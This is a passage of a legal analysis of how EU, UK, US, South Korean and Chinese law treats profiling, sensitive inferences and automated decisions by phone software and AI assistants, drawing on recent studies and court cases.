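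A company that answers an access request can also send personal data to the wrong person. In 2019 James Pavur, then a doctoral student at Oxford, asked about 150 organisations for his fiancée's data, writing in her name with her agreement. Of the 83 that held some, about a quarter sent it without checking who was asking. Article 12 allows a controller with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity to ask for proof. Phone makers can check identity more easily than most controllers, because a request can come from the unlocked phone itself.

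The three studies are only a rough guide to what a phone owner would receive today, because the first two concern answers from before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and none covers AI assistants. The more recent *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a study by the German political foundation FES that draws on experts in ten member states, finds that workplace data rights are widely underenforced.

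### The Omnibus and abusive requests

Under Article 12(5), a controller can already refuse or charge a fee for a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to extend this to requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Controllers would have needed less evidence to show that a request was excessive, and overly broad requests would also have counted as excessive.

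German employers had asked for something like this. In its *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026), the national employers' confederation, BDA, complains that employees in dismissal disputes file access requests to improve their negotiating position and offer to drop them for more money. The BDA says employers in Germany could once reject such requests. In October 2023, however, the Court of Justice held in a case about a patient's medical records (C-307/22) that people need not justify a request and may make one for reasons unrelated to data protection.

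Critics value the right partly because people can use it for those other reasons. *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025), published on the German constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the proposal would restrict a tool that journalists, workers and campaigners use to uncover unlawful practices, and that it closely copies industry demands. Employees in many member states have no general procedure for making an employer disclose documents before trial, so an access request may be their only way to obtain evidence.

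A study for the European Trade Union Institute, published in November 2026, examined how four workplace cases that ended in enforcement or a successful claim would have gone under the proposed rules (reported in Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). The cases included those against Uber and Ola in Amsterdam, in which drivers used access requests to learn how the apps matched, priced and rated them. The researchers, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, argue that under the Commission's wording a platform could have replied that the drivers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute, and that the drivers might have had to narrow their requests or go to court to obtain the information.

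They also conclude that Uber could more easily have defended its automated fraud checks, since it could have argued that they were necessary for the contract even if a human could have done the work. This conclusion is less convincing for the drivers who won, since Uber would still have had to let them contest the decision.

The method can only find losses, because workers or regulators won every case in the sample. It cannot be used to estimate how often the change would have spared an employer a request made only to extract a payment. Still, the result on access follows fairly directly from the Commission's wording, since gathering evidence about unpaid hours is plainly a purpose other than data protection.

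The Council's compromise text of 21 May 2026 moves away from that wording, and its recital on access no longer relies on the person's purpose. A request counts as excessive if the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention. Examples include offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, which addresses the BDA's complaint, and deliberately provoking a breach to claim compensation. Repeated requests are not automatically excessive, and member states have removed the lower standard of proof.

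One of the new examples, which covers people who use a right "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure", could still cause trouble for workers. A driver who wants evidence for a lawsuit is trying to win the case rather than disrupt it, but a platform's lawyers would quote those words. This wording dates from May and may have changed before governments settled their position in October.

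Platform workers should depend less on the GDPR than other employees, because the Platform Work Directive gives them a separate right to an explanation. Platforms must give written reasons when they restrict, suspend or close an account, and must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. But workers cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has passed legislation to implement it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) lists only three member states that had adopted the necessary laws by 1 December 2026, the day before the deadline: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. In the other 24, a courier locked out of their app will mostly have to start with an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR.

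## Profiling that falls short of an Article 22 decision

A loan refusal has a date, a result and an identifiable company responsible, but most profiling on phones produces nothing so definite. A phone may rank messages, infer from a week of short replies that its owner is unhappy, choose an advert, or record that she is trying to have a child. A notification that arrives two hours late rarely has the significant effects that Article 22 requires.

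### How small effects add up

Suppose the assistant sorts notifications, and its model predicts that the owner doesn't care about job alerts, so it moves them from the lock screen to an evening summary. Over a year she receives 100 alerts. She would have opened 60 on the lock screen, but she opens only 20 in the summary. If one opened alert in 50 leads to a job, moving a single alert cuts the chance that it leads to a job from 1.2% to 0.4%, which hardly anyone would call significant. But over the year, her chance of finding at least one job this way falls from about 70% to 33%.

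Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, discuss the same problem in advertising. Showing someone an advert hardly looks like a significant decision, since it binds nobody and people can ignore it. But commercial decisions that seem trivial one at a time can add up, and their cumulative effect on a whole group may be worrying. Edwards and Veale ask whether a decision has to be significant for the individual or for society. The wording of Article 22 points to the individual, so a pattern that shows up only across a million phones does little to help any one owner rely on it.

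The owner could argue that the relevant decision is the rule that moves all her job alerts, not its effect on each one. The Amsterdam court reasoned similarly about Uber's allocation of trips. The 2018 guidelines also accept that adverts can sometimes have significant effects, for example when someone in financial difficulty regularly sees adverts for expensive loans. But on a phone the effects often come from several companies, such as those behind the assistant, a shopping app and a game, and Article 22 has no method for adding up the decisions of separate controllers. The owner would also have to show what she would have seen without the profile, which she can't know.

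Lawmakers considered a wider rule than the final Article 22. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, a thesis written while the GDPR was still a draft, describes the Commission's original article on "measures based on profiling". One data protection authority thought this article should cover profiling for personalised adverts. The article would also have banned measures based only on special category data, and this ban did not mention significant effects. The equivalent paragraph in the final GDPR covers only decisions that already fall under Article 22.

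The same threshold limits other duties. Article 22 decisions are the only ones for which the GDPR clearly requires a controller to explain the logic of its software. One of the express triggers for an impact assessment also depends on significant effects, although the decision need not be fully automated.

### What models can infer from a phone

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can infer from data shared through ordinary app permissions. Their app asked 465 adults in the United States for access to their photos, calendar, contacts and location. It sent a university server each person's current location and up to ten photos, 5,000 contacts, and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders. Freely available Llama models then produced five inferences about each person, usually in under three minutes.

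The participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. One correct inference was that a participant had ADHD and took Concerta for it. Other outputs suggested a pregnancy, based on an ultrasound appointment in a calendar, and membership of the Mormon church, based on organisation names in a contact list. Medical conditions featured in 8.5% of the inferences, religion in 4.5%, mental health in 2.6%, politics in 2.4% and sexual orientation in 1.4%. Almost a quarter were about "you or someone close to you", so one person's permission also exposed friends and relatives.

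Some of the inferences, such as owning a suburban home on a moderate to high income, were vague enough to fit many people, which probably raised the ratings. The researchers also told the models to look for sensitive facts. The study therefore shows what an app could do with these permissions but gives little evidence of how many apps do it. A company with more photos and better models could presumably infer more.

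*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT's memories, which are notes it stores for use in later conversations. Eighty users obtained their chat histories through the GDPR right of access and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 memories, only 4% of which users had asked for. About 7% of the memories contained special category data, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Around half of the memories recorded something psychological, such as a goal or a fear of failure.

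These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average in a sample of 100 memories. The study's figure of 28% for memories containing personal data is also far too low in law, because any note about an identifiable account holder is personal data.

The visible results of profiling can be harmless. In *Beyond Permissions*, Khalilov, Chen and colleagues (2025) fed an Android phone false sensor data for invented people. Fitness apps awarded badges for exercise that nobody had done, and shopping apps adapted their content to a false location. The results are preliminary, and the method can detect only changes on the screen, so it would miss an app selling a profile.

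### The right to object

The right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR is strongest against direct marketing. People can object at any time without giving a reason, and the company must then stop both the marketing and the profiling behind it. It must also tell them about this right clearly and separately from other information, at the latest when it first communicates with them.

To object to other profiling, a person has to give reasons relating to her own situation. The company may continue if it can show compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or if it needs the data for legal claims. A phone owner who has left a violent partner has a good reason to object to an assistant that keeps suggesting she call him. Someone who simply dislikes being profiled has a weaker case, though the company still has the burden of proof.

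The general right to object applies only if the company relies on legitimate interests or a public task. A phone maker might instead sell a "personal" assistant and argue that it needs the profile to perform the contract. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court of Justice doubted a similar argument about Facebook, where personalised content was useful to users but did not appear necessary. If the maker relies on consent, the phone's owner can withdraw it without giving a reason, which protects her about as well as an objection to marketing. Her relatives lack this protection because they never gave consent.

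People also need to know that a profile exists before they can object to it, and some products make this easier than others. In 1,171 experiments over 20 months, *Echoes of Privacy* (2024) confirmed that Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa profiled users from voice requests, but found no evidence that Siri did. All three offered an opt-out, but only Google let users delete or correct individual labels.

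### Sensitive facts that nobody disclosed

Article 9 applies even when the processing has no significant effect on the person. It prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, health data, data on sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A phone company will mostly have to rely on the exception for explicit consent.

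The Court of Justice has extended the Article 9 prohibition on processing sensitive data to facts that someone can deduce from other data. In the Lithuanian case on declarations of interests (C-184/20), it held that publishing the name of a spouse or partner was covered because the name could reveal a person's sexual orientation.

*Meta Platforms* (C-252/21) concerned visits to websites and apps connected with the subjects listed in Article 9, such as dating apps. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data reveal a listed fact about the user or anyone else, whether or not the fact is true or the company wanted to know it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings all the data under the prohibition. In 2024 the Court held in C-21/23 that an order for medicine from an online pharmacy is health data, even if the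 customer might be buying it for somebody else.

Under this case law, an inaccurate guess that someone is ill is just as sensitive as an accurate one. The judgments also make it hard to say where Article 9 ends, since almost any inbox reveals somebody's health or religion. The argument that messages become special category data only when a phone maker's software draws such a conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Court's disregard for the company's aims. It is weaker still for a language model, which can draw almost any conclusion on request. Chung and Badhe use the term "inference amplification" for software that produces a sensitive fact not stated directly in any source.

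However, Article 9 covers only the categories it lists. It doesn't list location or finances, the two largest categories in the study by Radway and colleagues, at 24.7% and 17.4% of inferences. Nor does it list debt, loneliness or impulsiveness, although these are useful to sellers. Inferring that a phone's owner is having a bad day probably doesn't concern her health, unlike inferring that she is depressed. The gap is large in ChatGPT's memories, where psychological notes were about seven times as common as special category data.

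Under Recital 51 of the GDPR, photographs are not automatically special category data, because they count as biometric data only when software processes them by specific technical means that can identify or authenticate a person. Detecting a face so that the camera can focus on it does not meet this test, but creating a face template that lets the phone recognise the same person later does.

### Advertising limits in the Digital Services Act

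The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online services, bans online platforms from showing two kinds of adverts, even with the user's consent. Platforms may not show adverts based on profiling with special category data, or adverts based on profiling with a user's personal data if they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor. They do not have to collect extra data to find out users' ages.

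Under the DSA, an online platform stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, as social networks and app stores do. Small companies are mostly exempt. An assistant that answers its owner privately doesn't spread anything to the public, so adverts in its answers would probably fall outside both bans. If the assistant picked the adverts because of a message about an illness, its maker would still need explicit consent under Article 9 of the GDPR.

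The DSA also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. This is the closest EU law comes to a general right to rankings without profiling, but it does not cover the order of notifications on a phone.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. It binds the provider, meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, whether or not that company receives personal data. A phone maker that is not a controller under the GDPR can therefore still have duties under the AI Act.

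#### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans systems that influence people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that do so by exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Recital 29 includes harm that accumulates over time, so a long series of loan adverts aimed at people in debt could break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities even though no single advert would. An assistant that hides job alerts by mistake would not break either ban, because it neither manipulates its owner nor exploits a weakness.

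Article 5 also bans AI that recognises emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It prohibits biometric categorisation that infers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation.

#### Emotion recognition outside work and school

Recognising emotions from biometric data elsewhere is lawful but high-risk. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it and design it for human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation and not binding, classify a smartwatch as high-risk if it infers its wearer's mood from voice or heart rate, even if only the wearer sees the result.

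The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition depends on the kind of input. The Act's concept of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's, since the data need not identify anybody. According to the draft, a system that infers emotions from how somebody types uses biometric data, but one that judges the tone of an article from its words doesn't. The same reasoning should apply to messages. Detecting fatigue or pain is not emotion recognition, and neither is merely noticing a smile.

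The same inference can therefore have a different legal status depending on the data behind it:

| Inference | Input | GDPR Article 9 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner is sad | voice | usually not covered | high-risk |
| The owner is sad | words of messages | usually not covered | neither banned nor listed |
| The owner is Muslim | face | covered | banned |
| The owner is Muslim | calendar entries | covered | neither banned nor listed |
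| The owner is short of money | messages from the bank | not covered | high-risk only for a listed use, such as credit scoring |

Reading a person's messages is often a better way to judge their mood than measuring their heart rate, so it is odd to draw the line between the two. People have more control over their words than over their pulse, which is one defence of the distinction, but they don't choose their words for a machine that assesses their mood.

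#### The high-risk list and profiling

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services such as credit. A provider can exempt a listed system that, for example, only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that people will make. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Profiling alone does not make an AI system high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. Software that ranks notifications profiles its user continuously, but it is not high-risk because Annex III does not mention notifications. Software that ranks job applicants is listed, and because it profiles them, its provider cannot claim the exemption for preparatory tasks.

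An all-purpose assistant could also count as high-risk because of how its provider describes it. Under the general principles in the European Commission's draft, a provider that presents a system as suitable for almost any task, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is taken to intend those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant screening job applicants.

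#### The dates set in 2026

The amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the dates relevant to profiling on phones are:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans in Article 5;
- 2 December 2026: new bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material;
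- 2 December 2027: the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III; and
- 2 August 2028: the duties for AI in products that already need outside safety checks under other EU laws.

The law firm COBALT points out that the transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date of 2 August 2026. They require deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them. A person who uses such a system privately is not a deployer, so the wearer of a mood-reading watch need not warn friends whose voices it also analyses. For makers of mood features, the delay to the high-risk rules matters most, because features on sale before December 2027 will get the same exemption for older systems as the lender's model.

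### Is the gap serious?

One argument that the gap is serious is that people may not know what can be inferred about them. Radway and colleagues found that participants' reported willingness to share phone data changed significantly after they saw what the app had inferred about them. Some may have exaggerated their concern because they thought the researchers expected it. Still, the change suggests that people grant permissions without realizing what a model can infer, and they cannot object to a profile they have never imagined. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, wrote in 2024 that capabilities such as emotion detection and persuasive promotion of ideas call for certain limitations. The AI Act restricts emotion detection mainly where it uses biometric data, and persuasion only where it is likely to cause significant harm.

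The opposing argument relies on the many duties that apply to every profile, however small its effects. A controller needs a legal basis, must keep the profile accurate and must give the person a copy on request. The Court has interpreted some of these duties quite strictly. In a case that Max Schrems brought against Meta (C-446/21, 2024), it held that data minimisation prevents a social network from using all the personal data it has for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. The same reasoning would count against an AI assistant that adds to its memory for years without selecting what to keep.

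Widening Article 22 would also be a poor remedy. Its main safeguard is human review, and someone reviewing the order of a person's notifications would have to read their messages, which for most people would be more intrusive than the ranking.

The existing duties seem sufficient on paper for profiles that a company keeps on its own servers, where the main problem is compliance. They are much weaker for profiles that stay on the phone, because these may have no controller. They are also much weaker when a company uses traits such as debt or loneliness for something other than marketing. Lawmakers could narrow this second gap by making the right to object unconditional for all personalisation. Companies would then only have to provide an off switch, without any manual review.

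### Applying the rules to the photo and assistant examples

The photo feature probably isn't profiling, and it may have no controller under the GDPR. But the AI Act applies to the phone maker as the provider, and Annex III of the Act may cover the feature. The annex includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Read literally, this covers a phone that compares a party guest's face with a gallery of named templates.

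Lawmakers were probably thinking of surveillance cameras, and a court might well exclude a private album. Otherwise the maker's best argument is that sorting pictures is a narrow procedural task, like sorting documents into categories, which is one of the AI Act's examples. The feature would lose that exemption if an update used the faces to assess the people in the pictures, for example to estimate their health. A search for pictures of people smiling would not count as emotion recognition under the Commission's draft, but a search for pictures in which a relative looks unhappy would make the feature an emotion recognition system.

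The assistant's memory is clearly a profile. If it records that the owner is looking for a new job, Article 9 does not apply, and her right to object depends on how the maker uses the note and on its legal basis. If the maker uses the note to advertise recruitment services to her, she can object and the maker must stop. If the maker uses it to decide which messages she sees first, she has to give reasons for objecting, and she has no right to object if the maker can rely on the contract.

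Article 9 applies as soon as the maker's servers process messages about the relative's illness. The owner cannot consent for her relative, so the maker needs another exception, and none obviously fits. Keeping health information out of the assistant's memory would not avoid Article 9, because the servers would still have to process the messages to identify that information.

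## Protections in the UK, the United States, South Korea and China

The UK, California, South Korea and China all give people some rights against decisions that software makes about them. They differ mainly on whether a company needs a particular justification beforehand or only has to respond when somebody objects. Their laws are less clear about AI that keeps all data on the phone. A federal appeals court in Chicago made the most direct ruling on this in August 2026, in a case about a gallery app much like the one in the photo example.

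### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as the UK GDPR when it left the EU, and has since begun to change it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026).

The UK's rules on automated decisions, much like the EU's, apply to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are made without meaningful human involvement. An EU company needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to make such decisions, but a UK company can rely on almost any legal basis, including legitimate interests, if it has safeguards in place.

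Two restrictions on fully automated decisions remain. If a decision uses any special category data, it requires explicit consent, or it must be based on a contract or a law and also serve a substantial public interest. A company also cannot make such decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for approved purposes, such as detecting crime, that does not require the usual balancing test. A lender that screens applicants for fraud on this basis must have a person make the decision or find another legal basis.

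Under Article 22C, the company must inform people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. In the EU, a similar right to an explanation came only with the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Article 22D is more worrying for applicants because it lets ministers define meaningful human involvement by regulation. With Parliament's approval, a government could declare that a one-minute check of a loan refusal is enough.

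#### The regulator's draft guidance

On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, published draft guidance on the new articles. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year.

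The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant decision. It also excludes systems that only apply a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An app that uses date of birth to turn away everyone under 18 is therefore probably outside the new articles, although Article 22 could cover it in the EU. The exclusion does not cover a lender's cut-off score, because a model has to evaluate each applicant before the cut-off can be applied.

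The draft treats any conclusion that may influence what somebody does next as a possible decision. That seems broad enough to include a credit score that one company sells to another. UK courts may take account of *SCHUFA* but are not bound by it, so the draft's wording matters to applicants.

The draft's conditions for meaningful human involvement resemble those in the EU's 2018 guidelines. The ICO expects companies to meet them for every decision before it takes effect, and does not consider occasional spot checks enough.

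When a decision may affect some people seriously and others hardly at all, the ICO advises companies to apply the safeguards to everybody unless they can reliably tell the two groups apart. This advice would matter for a phone maker whose age estimates wrongly block thousands of adults from an app, since it can't know which of them need the app for work. The draft also treats some manipulation as significant, such as a game that profiles children and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. Ordinary video recommendations and generative AI summaries of meetings usually don't count as significant, according to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026).

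The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that repeating a privacy notice does not satisfy the duty to inform. If software refuses someone a loan, that person might need to know which data it used, what period the data covered and which risk factors it identified. The deadlines for responding to a challenge are the same as in the EU.

#### Smart devices and phones

In June 2026 the ICO also finished its guidance for makers of connected products such as smart speakers, televisions and fitness trackers. According to the ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026), makers should switch on protective settings by default, ask for consent through a clear opt-in, and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. Most makers will need an impact assessment.

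The ICO's *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services* explains that the guidance covers a phone only where it enables, configures or controls a connected product. The draft excluded phones altogether, but this changed after a respondent pointed out that it seemed to leave out the apps people use to run their devices. The guidance therefore covers an app for setting up a fitness tracker, but not a phone's own gallery or assistant.

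Phones are still subject to the underlying law. Regulation 6 of the UK's privacy and electronic communications rules is the British version of the terminal equipment rule, and the UK GDPR keeps the household exemption. The 2025 draft text in the ICO's *What information do IoT products use?* states that the law applies to anyone who provides the means for household processing. Read literally, that would make every phone maker responsible for its gallery app. But the ICO's reasoning and most of its examples concern manufacturers that process data for their own purposes, often on their servers, so the photo example is about as unsettled in the UK as in the EU.

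Under the same draft, an inference is special category data if a company intends to draw it, whereas the EU's Court of Justice disregards intent. A lender whose model uses the list of installed apps without trying to infer who is religious therefore has a better argument in the UK that Article 22B's restriction does not apply.

### California's rules on automated decisions

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so protection depends on state laws and federal laws for particular sectors. California has some of the most detailed rules on automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) finalised them in September 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to larger businesses and those that trade in a lot of personal information.

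California's rules on automated decisionmaking apply to technology that processes personal information to "replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted in Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. They do not cover a decision if a human reviewer can interpret the output, weighs it with other information and has authority to change the result. Manatt contrasts this with the Colorado Privacy Act, which also covers automated processing that humans review or take part in.

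In California, a decision is significant if it provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare, according to JD Supra's *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations*. Targeted advertising alone does not count. Businesses can apply this closed list more easily than the European test of "similarly significant" effects, but it leaves gaps. For example, a phone that wrongly rejected a self-employed plumber's calls as scams could ruin the business, yet the rejection would not be a significant decision unless a court treated lost customers as lost contracting opportunities.

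People get three things under the rules:

- **Notice.** Before using the technology, a business has to state its specific purpose and the right to opt out, according to White & Case's *CPPA Finalizes Rules*. StateScoop adds that the notice must cover the logic involved and the potential risks.
- **Opting out.** A business must offer two ways to do this, with some exceptions. The main one applies if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.
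- **Access.** People can ask for details of how the technology was used to decide about them, as the National Law Review reports.

Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027, and those that start later must comply before first using it. Separate risk assessment duties began in January 2026. Businesses must send the regulator a summary of their assessments and an attestation that they completed them by 1 April 2028, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

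The rules may give little protection to the applicant in the lending example, even though they mention lending. The California act exempts personal information that is subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial privacy, which generally includes what a lender collects from people applying for personal loans. The applicant would depend mainly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to notify people of a refusal, normally within 30 days, and to give specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. These duties apply whether an employee or a model made the decision, but the act gives no right to human review.

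California's rules apply when a business uses the technology to make a significant decision, even if the model runs on the phone. The photo feature makes no such decision, so they do not cover it. The phone maker probably also has few other duties under the California act, which focuses on businesses that collect personal information, because it neither receives nor accesses the face templates.

### Illinois and face data that stay on the phone

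The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand, retina or iris. A company "in possession of" such data must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them. Before it collects or otherwise obtains the data, it must inform the person in writing and receive a written release.

People can sue for breaches of Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. Each scan could once count as a separate breach, so a negligent company that scanned the same face in 500 photographs without a release might have faced a claim of $500,000 from one person. In 2024, Illinois limited each person to one recovery. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies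 Retroactively* (2026), a federal appeals court held in April 2026 that this limit also applies to cases that were already pending.

#### *Barnett v. Apple*

In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), iPhone users sued over Touch ID and Face ID, which unlock the phone by fingerprint or face. According to Duane Morris' *Illinois Appellate Court Affirms Dismissal Of BIPA Class Action Lawsuit*, they argued that Apple possessed their biometric data because its software collected and analysed it. The Illinois Appellate Court disagreed, regarding the phone and its software as tools that users employ to capture their own biometric information. Users had chosen these features and could turn them off and delete the data, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Apple kept copies on its servers.

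The photo example is harder because the software scans other people's faces, and trial courts have disagreed about similar features. In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021), a federal court in southern Illinois let part of a case about Apple's Photos app proceed because the users alleged that only Apple could access the face data or switch off the collection. In *Bhavilai v. Microsoft* (2024), a federal court in northern Illinois dismissed a claim about face scanning in Windows, reasoning that controlling the software did not mean controlling the data.

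#### *G.T. v. Samsung*

The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, sided with the *Bhavilai* approach in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* on 7 August 2026 (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). The complaint alleged that Samsung's Gallery app scans every saved picture for faces, makes a face template from each one and groups matching pictures. It also alleged that users could not turn this off and that Samsung decided what the app collected and how it stored the data.

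The court held that "possession", "collect", "capture" and "obtain" all require some control over the data. It compared the app to a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a face onto paper, and whose seller has no control over the portraits. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the face data were stored anywhere except on their devices, or that Samsung could access, modify or use them. Samsung's cloud backup for photographs did not show that Samsung also backed up the templates, and the statement in its privacy policy that it "may collect" biometrics was too general.

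By contrast, the EU test for a controller does not require access to the data. The plaintiffs' allegation that Samsung decided whether and how the app scanned faces would be central to an EU case, but it did not help them in Chicago. A guest at the party would have no stronger claim than the phone's owner, because the court's reasoning did not depend on whose phone it was. The proposed class included anyone in Illinois whose biometric data Samsung had collected.

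The comparison with a drawing aid is not entirely fair, because a prism traces a face only when somebody chooses to draw it, whereas the app allegedly scanned every picture, including those the user received from others, and gave the user no way to stop it. The court's better argument is that BIPA governs whoever holds biometric data, and on the facts alleged Samsung held none. The court also accepted that companies know far more about their systems than customers do, but still required plaintiffs to support their claims before they could demand internal documents.

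The court assumed without deciding that face templates count as biometric data under BIPA. It was also predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would read the state law, and that court could disagree. In a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026), four lawyers at Mayer Brown advise companies to design products that send no face data to any server and leave the company no way to access the data. If a product sends face data to a server or lets the company access it, they expect the company to need a different defence.

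A lawsuit over Apple's Photos app may test this. On 5 June 2026 a federal judge in southern Illinois certified three classes of iPhone users who say Apple collected their face data without consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). MLex's *In US privacy case over Apple Photo app, plaintiffs win class certification* (2026) reports that the judge thought it unnecessary to ask what each user knew about the feature. Her court must now follow the Samsung ruling, so the users will probably have to prove that Apple itself can control the data on their phones.

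### South Korea

Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, covers decisions made by completely automated systems, including AI. According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, these are final decisions that affect someone's rights or obligations and are made without substantive human intervention.

Under the article, people can request an explanation or review of any such decision, but can refuse it only if it significantly affects their rights or obligations, according to Chambers' *Concretizing Rights of Data Subjects in the AI Era*. A company that receives a request may have to remove the person from the automated process, have a human redo the work or explain the decision. It must also publish its criteria and procedures where people will easily notice them, Legal 500 reports.

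In South Korea, the right to refuse an automated decision does not cover decisions based on consent, legal authorisation or contract under Article 15 of the act, according to the English text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*. These exclusions roughly match the EU's three exceptions. A South Korean lender that relies on its loan contract can therefore insist on an automated decision. The right to request an explanation has no such exception and will usually be more useful.

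In September 2024 the data protection regulator issued a notice on how to tell whether a decision is automated, whether its impact is significant and when a company may restrict the right to refuse, according to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*. Borrowers have similar rights under the Credit Information Act, which also lets them submit favourable information and request a recalculation. This right would help the applicant whose bank wrongly returned her direct debits.

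A separate law on AI was due to take effect on 22 January 2026, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). It imposes transparency and safety duties on AI providers.

These rights apply wherever the software runs. Article 37-2 covers only decisions, however, so it does not help people whose faces a phone merely sorts. South Korea's counterpart to the EU's terminal equipment rule, Article 22-2 of the Network Act, was written specifically for phones. An app provider must explain which information and functions on the phone it wants to access and obtain consent. It must also separate essential from optional access, and may not deny the service to someone who refuses optional access. The lender would struggle to show that the list of installed apps is essential to a small loan.

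### China

#### Article 24

China's Personal Information Protection Law has applied since November 2021. It defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to analyse or evaluate matters such as a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit, and then deciding. Article 24 sets three rules for this:

- The decision process must be transparent and the results fair. A company may not use it to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms.
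- Marketing and recommendations that a company sends automatically must come with an option that is not based on personal characteristics, or with an easy way to refuse.
- If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, they can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

China's rule on marketing applies even when a decision has no major effect on the person, so it covers some everyday profiling that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. China's right of refusal is also wider than South Korea's, because a company cannot override it by citing consent or a contract. But Article 24 does not specify what happens after a refusal. A lender could reply that it offers small loans only through its app, although the applicant could sue under Article 50 if it rejected her request.

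China's Personal Information Protection Law treats financial accounts and records of a person's movements as sensitive information, alongside health, religious and biometric data. A company that relies on consent must get separate consent to process this information. Article 9 of the GDPR does not include financial or location data in its special categories, so a loan applicant is better protected in China in this respect.

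People handling information for personal or household affairs are exempt, as in the EU. A company has duties if it decides independently why and how to handle the information, which leaves the same doubt about whether a phone maker that never receives the information has duties. Rules on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025 require companies to keep face data inside the recognition device and not send them over the internet, unless the person gives separate consent or another law provides otherwise.

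#### Assistants that operate other apps

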